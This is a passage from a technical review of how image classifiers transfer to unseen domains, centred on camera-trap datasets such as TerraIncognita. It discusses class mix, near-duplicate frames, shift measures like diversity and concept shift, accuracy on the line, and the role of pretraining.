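3. Images from even days at those ten locations were for training and validation, and no sequence had frames in both.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" alternated days between training and testing because a split at a single date had added a second problem, seasonal changes in the vegetation and the animals present. With alternating days, a location that appears in both sets looks much the same in each.

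The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 13,553 images. The table gives its error rates in per cent, excluding empty frames. In the "sequence" rows, a sequence counts as correct if its most confident prediction is correct.

| | Known locations | New locations | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, single frames | 19.06 | 41.04 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
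| Whole images, sequence | 17.70 | 34.53 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Cropped animals, single frames | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Cropped animals, sequence | 7.06 | 15.77 | 8.7 | 2.2 |

On whole images, the error more than doubled at new locations. Including empty frames barely changed the errors (20.83% at known locations and 41.08% at new ones), although Beery and colleagues had suspected that having to detect animals as well as name them might make the network rely more on familiar backgrounds. When one correct frame was enough for a sequence to count as correct, the error was still 14.92% at known locations and 28.69% at new ones.

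"Recognition in Terra Incognita" plots each class's error against its number of training images. On the fitted lines, a class with 500 training images has about the same error at known locations as a class with 10,000 has at new ones. The lines fit the points loosely (the average $r^2$ is 0.26), so this factor of 20 is rough.

### What cropping shows about the background

For the cropped condition, online workers drew a box around each animal, and Beery and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the contents of the boxes. This roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 points to 11.4. Cropping also enlarges the animal, because the network receives both full images and crops at 299 by 299 pixels, so the result doesn't establish that unfamiliar backgrounds cause half of the loss.

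The results at known locations help separate the two effects. Cropping lowered the error there by 10.9 points, even though the background was familiar and should seldom have misled the network, so most of that gain probably came from making the animal easier to see. At new locations, cropping lowered the error by 21.5 points. If enlargement contributed about as much there, removing unfamiliar surroundings accounts for the other 10.6 points. This estimate is rough because there was more error to remove at new locations, and enlargement may have helped more there. Cropping reduced the error by a larger fraction at known locations, so it did not narrow the relative gap between known and new locations.

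The 11.4 points that remain after cropping must have other causes. A crop still contains some ground and leaves, and cameras differ in flash, angle and distance from the animals. An individual animal may also return to the same camera, so a classifier tested at a known location may have been trained on images of the same raccoon. Some mistakes at new locations look like ordinary confusion between species. In one sequence the classifier labeled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, and in another it labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. Pasting the same animals onto backgrounds from other cameras would test the effect of background more directly.

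Detecting an animal transfers to new locations better than identifying its species. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, networks that draw boxes around animals. On single frames, the detectors' mean average precision fell from about 77% at locations seen in training to about 71% at new ones. When only the most confident box in each sequence counted, the score was about 85% at both.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, turned this into a practical system, with one detector for all regions and a separate classifier for each project, trained on cropped images of that project's animals. The detector worked well on snowy images from Idaho, although it had not trained on any camera-trap images with snow. The system mostly avoids the problem of new locations by requiring each project to label some of its own images.

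### Newer networks on the same locations

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, repeated the 2018 comparison with several versions of CLIP, on images that a detector had cropped to the animals. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two models in the table were trained on images from the known locations. WildCLIP is a version of CLIP with a fine-tuned image encoder.

| | Known locations | New locations | Gap in points |
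|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 39.1 | 34.7 | 4.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 78.1 | 67.2 | 10.9 |
| WildCLIP | 91.7 | 84.5 | 7.2 |

WildCLIP made fewer mistakes at new locations than the linear classifier made at known ones. Its gap between known and new locations is also smaller than the 11.4-point gap reported in 2018, though the image crops are not identical.

CLIP had not trained on either group of locations, yet its zero-shot accuracy was 4.5 points lower on the nine "new" ones. These locations may have harder images, or more of the species that CLIP recognises poorly. If so, part of the gap in the 2018 experiment would have appeared even if the network had trained at all the locations. Subtracting 4.5 points from the other gaps would be wrong, because CLIP is right only a third of the time and may get different images wrong from the other models. Still, comparing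 accuracy between two groups of locations is a less reliable way to measure the effect of new locations than comparing two models on the same images.

### Four cameras as four domains

The benchmark version of TerraIncognita is much smaller, with 24,788 images in ten classes from four camera locations. According to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), these are the four locations with the most images, over 4,000 each.

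ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 47.2% on TerraIncognita, compared with 59.0% for Inception-v3 at new locations in 2018, even though TerraIncognita has fewer classes. The lower accuracy could be due to differences in the network, image size or number of training cameras, or to the benchmark testing on a single camera at a time.

Beery and colleagues found similar class proportions in their two test sets and concluded that class mix probably did not explain their gap. But each of those test sets pools nine or ten locations. Individual locations each have, in their words, a "different and peculiar distribution", and pooling averages out much of that variation. Each TerraIncognita domain is a single location, so its class mix is not averaged in this way.

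Beery and colleagues show the mix of classes at each camera only in a chart without printed counts, so its effect on the four-camera version has to be judged indirectly. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 546 camera traps from 17 datasets and found that the two most common classes made up about 71% of the images at the average camera. The most common class alone must therefore average at least half of that, so always guessing each camera's most common class would be right at least 35.5% of the time on average. Zero-shot CLIP scored 33.4% on TerraIncognita. The cameras are different, but this suggests that random guessing, at 10%, is far too low a baseline for camera traps.

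Class mix can change a score even if the network recognises every species equally well at both cameras. If a share $q_k$ of a camera's images belongs to class $k$, and the network gets a share $a_k$ of that class right, its accuracy at the camera is

$$\sum_k q_k\, a_k.$$

Suppose a network recognises 95% of raccoons and 60% of bobcats wherever it is used. At a camera where 80% of the animals are raccoons and the rest are bobcats, it scores 88%. Where the proportions are reversed, it scores 67%. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the mix of species, not from unfamiliar scenery. A network that has learned to favour raccoons in unclear images will also recognise fewer bobcats, so the accuracy on a given species, $a_k$, may itself fall.

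Gan and Wei report accuracy for each camera. All the models in the table start from the same CLIP network, and the last three models were then trained on the three cameras other than the one being tested.

| | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 51.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| CoOp (only the prompt trained) | 41.4 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 44.6 |
| CLIPood | 73.9 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 46.6 |
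| SHED | 75.9 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 48.4 |

Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy varies by 28 points across camera locations. It uses no source cameras, so this spread must come from which animals appear in the target images, how clearly, and how often. The ranking of locations also changes with training. L38 is last for zero-shot CLIP, but first for CoOp and second for CLIPood and SHED.

The most suggestive results come from CoOp, which trains only the prompt, so every image keeps its feature vector from zero-shot CLIP and only the vectors for the class names change. Training the prompt raised accuracy by 30 points at L38 and lowered it by 10 at L100. We would expect this if the classes that are common at the other cameras are also common at L38 but rarer at L100. Other explanations are possible. For example, the new class vectors may suit the lighting at some cameras better than at others.

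The 2018 conclusion therefore does not carry over to the benchmark. Class mix probably contributes to the transfer loss there, but how much cannot be determined from these scores. Publishing the accuracy for each class at each camera would help considerably in answering this. Averaging accuracy over classes instead of images would correct for having more images of a hard species, but not for a model's learned preference for common species.

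### Near-identical frames and the 92.4% reference

The transfer loss also depends on the target-trained reference of 92.4%, which Teterwak and colleagues measured on a random fifth of each camera's images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, warns against such random splits because they can put nearly identical frames, taken seconds apart in one burst, in both the training and test sets. A network can then succeed by matching test images to near copies in its training set.

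Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also split each domain 80/20 at random, and they mention no rule for keeping a burst together. It's easy to work out how often such a split separates frames of the same burst. If each image has a 20% chance of being in the test set, then a test image from a burst of $k$ frames has at least one companion in the training set with probability

$$1 - 0.2^{\,k-1}.$$

Unless a rule prevents frames from the same burst from being split between training and test, the chance that a test image has a near copy among the training images is 80% for a burst of two frames, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. The 92.4% figure is therefore very probably too high.

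Recent camera-trap studies avoid putting near copies of the same image on both sides of a split. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared images from Japan, groups consecutive frames taken at most 120 seconds apart into bursts and keeps each burst together. *Standing on Open Shoulders* assigns whole groups of images to one side of the split. A later check found no near copies across the split, but 16–18% of the validation and test images showed the same camera view as a training image, with different content. A reference model trained on the target domain can legitimately share views with the test set, because learning the place is part of what it should gain from that training, but its training set should not include near copies of the test images.

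Only the reference needs correcting, because the ordinary scores for unseen cameras come from a network trained on no frames from the target camera.

The 2018 experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the correction. Inception-v3 correctly classified 80.9% of whole images from known locations when the training and test images came from different days. If the true reference accuracy for TerraIncognita were also 80.9%, ERM's transfer loss would be 42 points instead of 53, and CLIPood's would be 22 instead of 34. A CLIP model trained on the four cameras would probably score above 80.9%, since Inception-v3 is an older network and had to distinguish 15 classes. The loss would then be correspondingly larger.

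TerraIncognita would still have the largest transfer loss of the five datasets if its reference accuracy were much lower. With ERM, DomainNet has the second-largest loss, at 19.9 points, and TerraIncognita's loss would be smaller than that only if its true reference accuracy were under 59%. With CLIPood, the threshold is 65%. Both thresholds are well below the accuracy Inception-v3 achieved at known locations in 2018.

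Near copies may also affect the choice of settings, but they are unlikely to be the main reason that source validation leads to poor settings on TerraIncognita. Source validation measures accuracy on held-back frames from the training cameras, so it may favour networks that have memorised particular bursts. This would fit the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which choosing settings on target images instead raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points on TerraIncognita, more than on any of the other four datasets. However, holding out an entire source camera for validation also avoids near copies, and ERM then reached only 46.2%, a point less than with source validation.

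### A known camera at a later time

A random split also mixes images from all seasons, so the reference model trains on images from the same months as its test images. A classifier trained on a camera's first few months of images and then used on later ones does not have that advantage.

Jeon and colleagues tested this situation by dividing each camera's images into periods of about 30 days, training on everything up to the end of one period, and testing on the next. They started from BioCLIP 2, a network like CLIP that was pretrained on images of living things, and gave it a list of the species known to occur at each camera. The images were cropped around the animals, with some background left in. Scores are averages over classes, so rare species count as much as common ones.

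They tried several ways of training at 20 cameras, which they had chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracy:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past images | 53.2 |
| Improved fine-tuning on past images | 82.2 |
| Improved fine-tuning on images from all periods | 90.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a camera's own past images lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, by 23 points on average. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to very unequal class sizes and to changes in the background and the mix of animals from one period to the next. Across the 546 cameras, the two most common classes at a camera had about 4,500 images on average, and the two least common had about 49.

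The improved version makes two changes. It trains only small matrices added to the network, which protects what BioCLIP 2 already knew. It also changes the loss for an image of class $y$ to

$$-\log \frac{n_y\, e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{\eta_c}},$$

where $\eta_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that class. The factors $n_c$ give common classes a head start during training, so the network has less reason to build that preference into its own scores. At test time the head start is gone. In a test with images from all periods, each change by itself improved accuracy by less than one per cent, but together they improved it substantially.

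The 8.2-point gap between the last two rows is roughly how much accuracy a model loses by not training on later images. Some of this loss may come from having fewer training images, since a model early in the sequence has seen only a few months of them. Either way, a reference that mixes all periods overstates the accuracy that training on the target camera would achieve in practice.

Even with training images from all periods, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot classification at 214 of the 546 cameras, so time was not the only difficulty. The improved version did worse at only 72. Training on a camera's own labelled images therefore does not guarantee a better classifier, and the same may also be true of reference models trained on the target domain in other datasets if the training is careless.

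### Whether more training cameras help

Three training cameras might provide too few backgrounds for a network to learn that background is irrelevant. Beery and colleagues tested this by training on cropped animals from one, two, three, five or ten locations. Accuracy at new locations stayed about the same beyond two training locations. More images from the same ten locations did not help much either. Accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

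They still expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten locations. The test also used crops, which remove most of the background. On whole images, as in TerraIncognita, more varied backgrounds might help more.

Larger collections exist, but their training and test images usually differ in several ways at once. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, by Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), has training images from 143 locations in the Southwest and test images from 100 locations in Idaho. A simple baseline, also trained on iNaturalist wildlife photographs, classified 27.6% of the Idaho images correctly. However, five of the eight Idaho classes (moose, wolf, black bear, pronghorn and elk) do not occur in the Southwest camera images. The network could learn these classes only from photographs taken by people, so the low score is weak evidence about the value of having many cameras.

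Moving between continents is harder still. Santamaria and colleagues trained small extra layers on top of CLIP with about 231,000 images from Snapshot Serengeti, a project with cameras at 225 locations in Africa. The model correctly classified 84.8% of new Serengeti images but only 16.2% of images from the nine new American locations of the 2018 experiment. CLIP without this training scored 34.7% on the same American images, so the training more than halved its accuracy. The African dataset has 46 classes and the American one 16, with largely different animals, so this is not domain generalisation in the usual sense. But it shows that training on images from many cameras can make a classifier worse elsewhere if the animals and landscapes are too different.

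Their own method, WildIng, adds a written description of each image, since a phrase such as "spotted coat and short tail" should stay true on any continent. After training on the African images, it scored 40.0% at the new American locations. That is only 2.4 points more than Long-CLIP, the network it builds on, scored without that training.

*WILDS* (2020) provides a fairer test of accuracy on new cameras. Its wildlife dataset has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, and the cameras are randomly split between training and testing, with 243 used for training. New cameras therefore tend to come from the same regions as the training cameras, and one unusual camera cannot determine the result. The median camera has only 194 images, compared with over 4,000 for each TerraIncognita camera. Adding cameras would not fix the dataset's labeling errors. Some ecologists label every frame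 of a sequence with the same animal, including frames that the animal has already left, so even a perfect classifier would lose points at both known and new cameras.

Measuring the effect of the number of cameras properly would require training on 3, 30 and 240 cameras while keeping the total number of images and the list of species fixed. Beery and colleagues' test comes closest to this, but it uses at most ten cameras.

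Broad pretraining is another way to gain variety, but its benefit varies between cameras. Without any training on the cameras, BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of Jeon and colleagues' 546 cameras, but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict how well the network would do at each camera from its average confidence on unlabelled images, but the correlation was only moderate and many cameras did not fit the pattern.

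## Whether the measured size of a shift predicts the loss

Pictures from two wildlife cameras look more alike to most people than a photograph and a cartoon do, yet ERM lost 53 points on TerraIncognita and only 12 on PACS. People's impressions may be a poor guide to how far apart two domains are. Two groups of researchers have instead measured the distance with neural networks. If larger measured distances went with larger losses in accuracy, that would be a simple explanation for why the losses differ so much between datasets.

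### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which source and target images can differ. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, such as the flat colours of cartoons when all the source images are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both sets but go with different classes in each. In Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, one class is mostly red in the source images and mostly green in the target images.

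Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the densities of a feature vector $z$ in the source and target images. Write $S$ for the feature values that occur in only one set and $T$ for those that occur in both. Both exclude features that determine the class in the same way everywhere, such as a digit's shape. The definitions are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

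Diversity shift is the average of the share of source images whose features never occur in the target and the share of target images whose features never occur in the sources. Correlation shift adds up how much the class probabilities differ between the sources and the target at each shared feature value, with more weight on values that are frequent in both. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

Suppose half the digits are red and half are green in both the source and target images. A red digit belongs to class A 90% of the time in the source images but 10% of the time in the target images, and a green digit 10% and 90% of the time. Each colour contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and half the sum over both colours gives a correlation shift of 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both sets. If every target digit were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the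 correlation shift zero.

For real photographs, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

1. Sample equally many images from each set, with every class equally common.
2. Train a network to tell which set an image came from, given the image and its class. The network is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and it first reduces each image to eight numbers.
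3. Estimate how densely each set fills the space of those eight numbers, by placing a small bell curve on every image's vector and adding up the curves.
4. Draw 10,000 random points from the pooled density. Where either set's density is practically zero, add the difference in density to the diversity shift. Where both are clearly above zero, compare the class probabilities and add the result to the correlation shift.

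The procedure works as intended on Colored MNIST. As Ye and colleagues made the link between colour and class more similar in the two sets, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero, while the diversity shift stayed at zero. Adding blue to the target digits raised the diversity shift to 0.93.

### Comparison with the transfer losses

The table compares these estimates with the transfer losses of Teterwak and colleagues' CLIP models. Ye and colleagues did not measure VLCS.

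| | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Transfer loss, ERM | Transfer loss, CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 53.4 | 33.9 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 19.9 | 6.8 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 11.2 | −2.1 |

TerraIncognita has the largest diversity shift and the largest loss, but across the other three datasets the two are barely related. PACS has nearly five times the diversity shift of OfficeHome, yet ERM loses about the same on both. DomainNet has about half the diversity shift of PACS and a larger loss. The correlation between diversity shift and ERM's loss is 0.63 across all four datasets and about zero without TerraIncognita. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but the mismatch between PACS and OfficeHome is large enough to rule out a close one.

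A ResNet-50 shows the same mismatch as CLIP. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the model's accuracy on unseen domains with its accuracy when the training and test images came from the same distribution. Accuracy was 10.8 points lower on unseen domains in PACS (85.5% against 96.3%) and 13.9 points lower in OfficeHome (66.5% against 80.4%). The drop was slightly larger in OfficeHome even though its diversity shift is much smaller.

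Noise in the estimates probably doesn't explain this either. Ye and colleagues give standard errors of 0.06 or less for these four datasets. These somewhat understate the uncertainty, because individual estimates for PACS ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with a ResNet-18, and one with another type of network was 2.68, which is impossible under the definition. But even the lowest ResNet-18 estimate for PACS is more than three times the OfficeHome figure.

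Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not show how difficult a dataset is. They intended the measures to indicate which training methods are likely to do well, but PACS and TerraIncognita fit even that use poorly. Diversity shift dominates both datasets, yet MMD, a method that makes the feature distributions of the source domains more alike, scored 0.2 points above ERM on PACS and 4.3 points below it on TerraIncognita.

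### Why a large shift can cost little

The network in step 2 learns any features that identify the domain, which may be unrelated to the classes. A lack of colour is enough to identify most sketches, so PACS would have a large diversity shift even if the classifier did not use colour. A smaller shift can also reduce accuracy as much on OfficeHome as a larger one does on PACS, because OfficeHome has classes that are harder to tell apart, such as pencils and markers.

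Diversity shift also has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when two domains have no features in common. Making the domains even less alike does not change the measure, but a classifier's accuracy may keep falling.

Step 1 removes label shift by counting a camera that records mostly raccoons as if it recorded all ten classes equally often. Differences in class mix between the four cameras therefore can't add to TerraIncognita's diversity shift, though they probably add to its transfer loss.

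A classifier can lose accuracy by relying on spurious features even where the measured correlation shift is zero. In TerraIncognita, where it is 0.00, a network can learn to associate particular rocks with raccoons. Those rocks are absent at the new camera, so the unfamiliar background counts as diversity shift. It would count as correlation shift if the same rocks appeared there beside a different animal.

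The estimate of correlation shift is also conservative. A point counts towards it only if both densities exceed 0.0005, and a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions has a peak density of only 0.0006. Points where the lower density is between 10⁻¹², the threshold for diversity shift, and 0.0005 count towards neither measure. Real features cluster, which raises the density, and the estimated correlation shift in Colored MNIST was 0.55. But the method could miss a weaker or more scattered correlation.

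Finally, the same shift can reduce accuracy by different amounts depending on how much training data there is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a test on Colored MNIST in which the strength of the colour signal stayed fixed. ERM scored 13 points below a reference model that used grey digits when there were 500 training images, but only 3 points below when there were 2,000.

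### Covariate shift and concept shift

In *NICO++* (2023), Zhang, He and colleagues proposed another pair of measures and applied them to VLCS as well. Covariate shift measures how much the images differ between the source and target domains, regardless of class. Concept shift measures how much the rules that assign classes to images differ, for example when the source data label a circle as class A and the target data label the same circle as class B.

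Write $L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)$ for the average disagreement between two classifiers on source images, and $L_{te}(h_1,h_2)$ for the same on target images. Covariate shift is the largest difference that any two classifiers can produce:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2}\,\big|L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)-L_{te}(h_1,h_2)\big|.$$

To get a high value, two classifiers have to disagree on nearly all the images from one side and agree on nearly all those from the other, which is only possible if the two sides are easy to tell apart. For concept shift, $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ are the labelling rules of the two sides. One measures how often they disagree on source images and how often on target images, and reports both the smaller and the larger value:

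$$M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}},\,M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}} = \min,\,\max\,\big\{L_{tr}(f_{tr},f_{te}),\;L_{te}(f_{tr},f_{te})\big\}.$$

To estimate covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50s from scratch, using two random source domains and two random target domains. VLCS has only five classes, so they used five random classes at a time from the other datasets. Estimating concept shift requires the labelling rules of the source and target domains, which are unknown, so they substituted two classifiers, one trained on the source images and the other on the target images.

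| | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value | Transfer loss, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 12.0 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 19.9 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 10.0 |
| OfficeHome | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 11.2 |

Covariate shift ranks PACS, DomainNet and OfficeHome in the same order as diversity shift, but with values much closer together. PACS has 1.4 times the covariate shift of OfficeHome, compared with nearly five times the diversity shift, and with uncertainties of about 0.05 on each covariate shift figure, the two might not differ at all. Covariate shift does not predict the losses any better, since DomainNet loses more accuracy than PACS despite its smaller measured shift.

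The larger concept-shift value looks more promising because it ranks DomainNet first and PACS second, as ERM's loss does. But the differences are mostly within the uncertainties, and the smaller value ranks DomainNet last. Even a clear match would be partly circular, because the estimate is itself close to a transfer loss. When a classifier trained on photographs and paintings disagrees with one trained on sketches about how to label a sketch, the usual reason is that the first has misclassified it.

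The two schemes also disagree most here. OoD-Bench assumes that the labelling rule is the same in every domain and finds no correlation shift in PACS or OfficeHome. NICO++ reports a substantial concept shift in both datasets, between 0.35 and 0.54. The two quantities are defined differently, so both results could be right in principle. But most of the concept shift measured in PACS probably comes from classifiers that failed to transfer, because a horse is labelled a horse in all four styles and the true rules are unlikely to disagree on about half of the images.

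Zhang and colleagues also prove two bounds on the target error $\varepsilon_{te}$ of any classifier with source error $\varepsilon_{tr}$:

$$M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{tr} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{te} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{tr} + M_{\text{cov}} + M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}.$$

With the estimates in the table, the upper bound allows the target error to exceed the source error by up to 76 points on PACS and 55 on DomainNet. This bound is far too loose to predict a loss of 10 or 20 points, and it is higher for PACS even though the actual loss is larger on DomainNet.

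The lower bound fails on PACS. It implies that any classifier's source and target errors must add up to at least 21%, but zero-shot CLIP's add up to about 8% with two domains as source and two as target. The theorem is sound, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For classifiers flexible enough to tell photographs from sketches every time, the covariate shift between those two domains would be 1, and the lower bound would rule out nothing. The figure of 0.325 probably reflects the limits of networks trained from scratch for 20 epochs.

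The two schemes also seem to differ on camera traps, though they used different datasets. TerraIncognita has a higher diversity shift than PACS, DomainNet or OfficeHome. Zhang and colleagues measured iWildCam, a larger camera-trap dataset from *WILDS*. Its covariate shift of 0.134 was the lowest of the eight datasets they compared, and its concept shift of 0.569 was second only to DomainNet's. Part of that concept shift may come from species being absent at many cameras, since the average iWildCam class occurs at fewer than 12 of more than 300.

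### Whether target accuracy rises with source accuracy

Another approach is to compare many models on one dataset and ask whether those with the highest source accuracy also have the highest target accuracy. Miller and colleagues found a strong linear relationship on several benchmarks and named it "accuracy on the line", as *Agreement-on-the-Line* recounts. (The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.)

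Such a line helps in choosing a model but does not imply a small transfer loss. If one model scores 80% on the sources and 40% on the target, and another scores 90% and 50%, the second is the better choice, but both score 40 points lower on the target than on the sources.

The pattern also varies between pairs of domains. In DomainNet, accuracy on the unseen domain rises with accuracy on the training domain for clipart and sketches, but for infographics and doodles it stays low whatever the training-domain accuracy. For sketches and photographs in PACS, models with almost the same accuracy on the training domain differ widely on the unseen one. Cameras L46 and L38 in TerraIncognita show no clear trend, which may be one reason why source validation worked so poorly for choosing settings on that dataset in 2020.

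In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) treat accuracy on the line, where higher source accuracy reliably goes with higher target accuracy, as a warning about the benchmark. Relying on spurious features should raise a model's accuracy on the sources and lower it on the target. They argue that a benchmark where both reliably rise together lacks the kind of shift that would expose this reliance.

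Colored MNIST illustrates the argument. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues used, a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in two domains and 10% of the time in the third. With the third as the target, a classifier that used only colour would score 85% on the sources and 10% on the target, while one that used only shape would score 75% on both. The classifier with higher source accuracy would therefore have lower target accuracy, and ERM scored 10.0% on the target. If colour instead matched the label 80% of the time in the target, the colour classifier would score 80% there, five points more than the shape classifier, and relying on a spurious feature would look like better generalisation.

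Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line. To build better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the data in ways no designer chose. If they are right, a good ERM score on a dataset with accuracy on the line is weak evidence that ERM learned features that hold across domains. The score still measures how accurate a network is under the changes of style or place in the dataset.

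Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly qualify this conclusion in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a second paper with the same first author. They argue that the line can result from averaging over very different target images. Their method, OODSelect, searches the target set for images on which the line does not hold. In widely used benchmarks, they found groups of images, sometimes more than half of the target set, on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Some standard datasets may therefore already contain harmful shifts that the average score hides. If so, reporting accuracy on these groups would help without requiring new data.

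A search for images on which better models do worse could find some by chance, so it matters that the images in each group were also similar in content. Even a genuine reversal can have more than one cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. This is a real possibility in DomainNet, where probably a few per cent of the labels are wrong.

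*ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods for predicting a model's target accuracy from unlabelled images also fail on datasets built around strong spurious correlations, but do much better on the individual classes of PACS. Agreement, the method with the best results in most classes, had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.84 to 0.92 in six of the seven classes and 0.68 in the other. A high rank correlation means that the predictions are in nearly the right order, but their values can still be far off.

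## What the pretrained network already knew

Nearly every network in the comparisons so far was pretrained on a million or more images from outside the five datasets. Teterwak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, using only the source domains. The table compares this network with networks given three kinds of pretraining. The second row comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* and the third from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

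| Pretraining | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 36.3 | 55.2 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet photographs without labels (ResNet-50) | 84.1 | 76.9 | 57.3 | – | 39.3 |
| ImageNet photographs with labels (ResNet-50) | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| 400 million captioned web images (OpenCLIP ViT-B/16) | 94.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 58.9 |

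Without pretraining, accuracy falls as the number of classes rises, from VLCS with five to DomainNet with 345. PACS scores 19 points below VLCS, so its first place in 2020 depended on pretraining. Even on VLCS, accuracy is only 55.2%, while always answering "person" would average about 48%.

The comparison is a little uneven because the first and last rows use MPA, the weight-averaging method, while the middle rows use ERM. The scores without pretraining might also be higher with different settings. Teterwak and colleagues' defaults suit fine-tuning, and a network that starts from random weights usually needs more and larger training steps. This matters most for DomainNet, which, unlike PACS and VLCS, has enough images to train a network from scratch.

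### What ImageNet's labels contribute

ImageNet pretraining trains a network on photographs and class labels, either of which may resemble those of the target domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* treats this as a leak of test information. Its main evidence is a comparison between training only the classifier head and training the whole network. Training only the head leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so the source images can't improve them.

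On PACS sketches, training the whole network was far better than training only the head (77.1% against 45.9%). The two were about equal on PACS photographs, and training only the head was better on OfficeHome (67.9% against 65.5%). Within PACS, training the whole network helped less on domains closer to ImageNet, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. A high score on photographs may therefore be weak evidence of what the network learned from the source domains.

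However, the head alone can also win because full fine-tuning damages features that were already good, which has nothing to do with labels. Removing the labels from pretraining is a more direct test. The second row of the table does this with MoCo-v2, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph. ERM then scores ten points lower on OfficeHome, but less than two points lower on PACS, VLCS and DomainNet. Most of the benefit of pretraining on those three datasets therefore doesn't depend on ImageNet's labels. (The DomainNet figures are only roughly comparable, because the network without labels trained on four source domains instead of five, and for longer.)

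OfficeHome may be different because ImageNet has classes for many of the same household objects, such as laptops, desktop computers and monitors. A network pretrained to tell these objects apart has already learned part of OfficeHome's task.

Pretraining without labels also changes the ranking of training methods. Among ten methods, RSC, which switches off the most influential features during training, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr, which learns invariances, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, another form of weight averaging, stayed first. The ranking after pretraining with labels had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking for training from scratch, compared with 0.58 for the ranking after MoCo-v2 pretraining.

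These changes are less dramatic than they sound. With MoCo-v2, only 1.4 points separate fourth place from tenth, and a correlation across ten methods is imprecise. MMD rose from tenth to fifth partly because the new experiments searched a different range of settings, after the old range had kept it from learning. Still, the result is a good reason not to read much into small differences between methods that start from the same ImageNet weights.

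### Pretraining with and without drawings

CLIP's training images include many drawings, so its high accuracy on drawn domains could come from training on similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by removing the drawings from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

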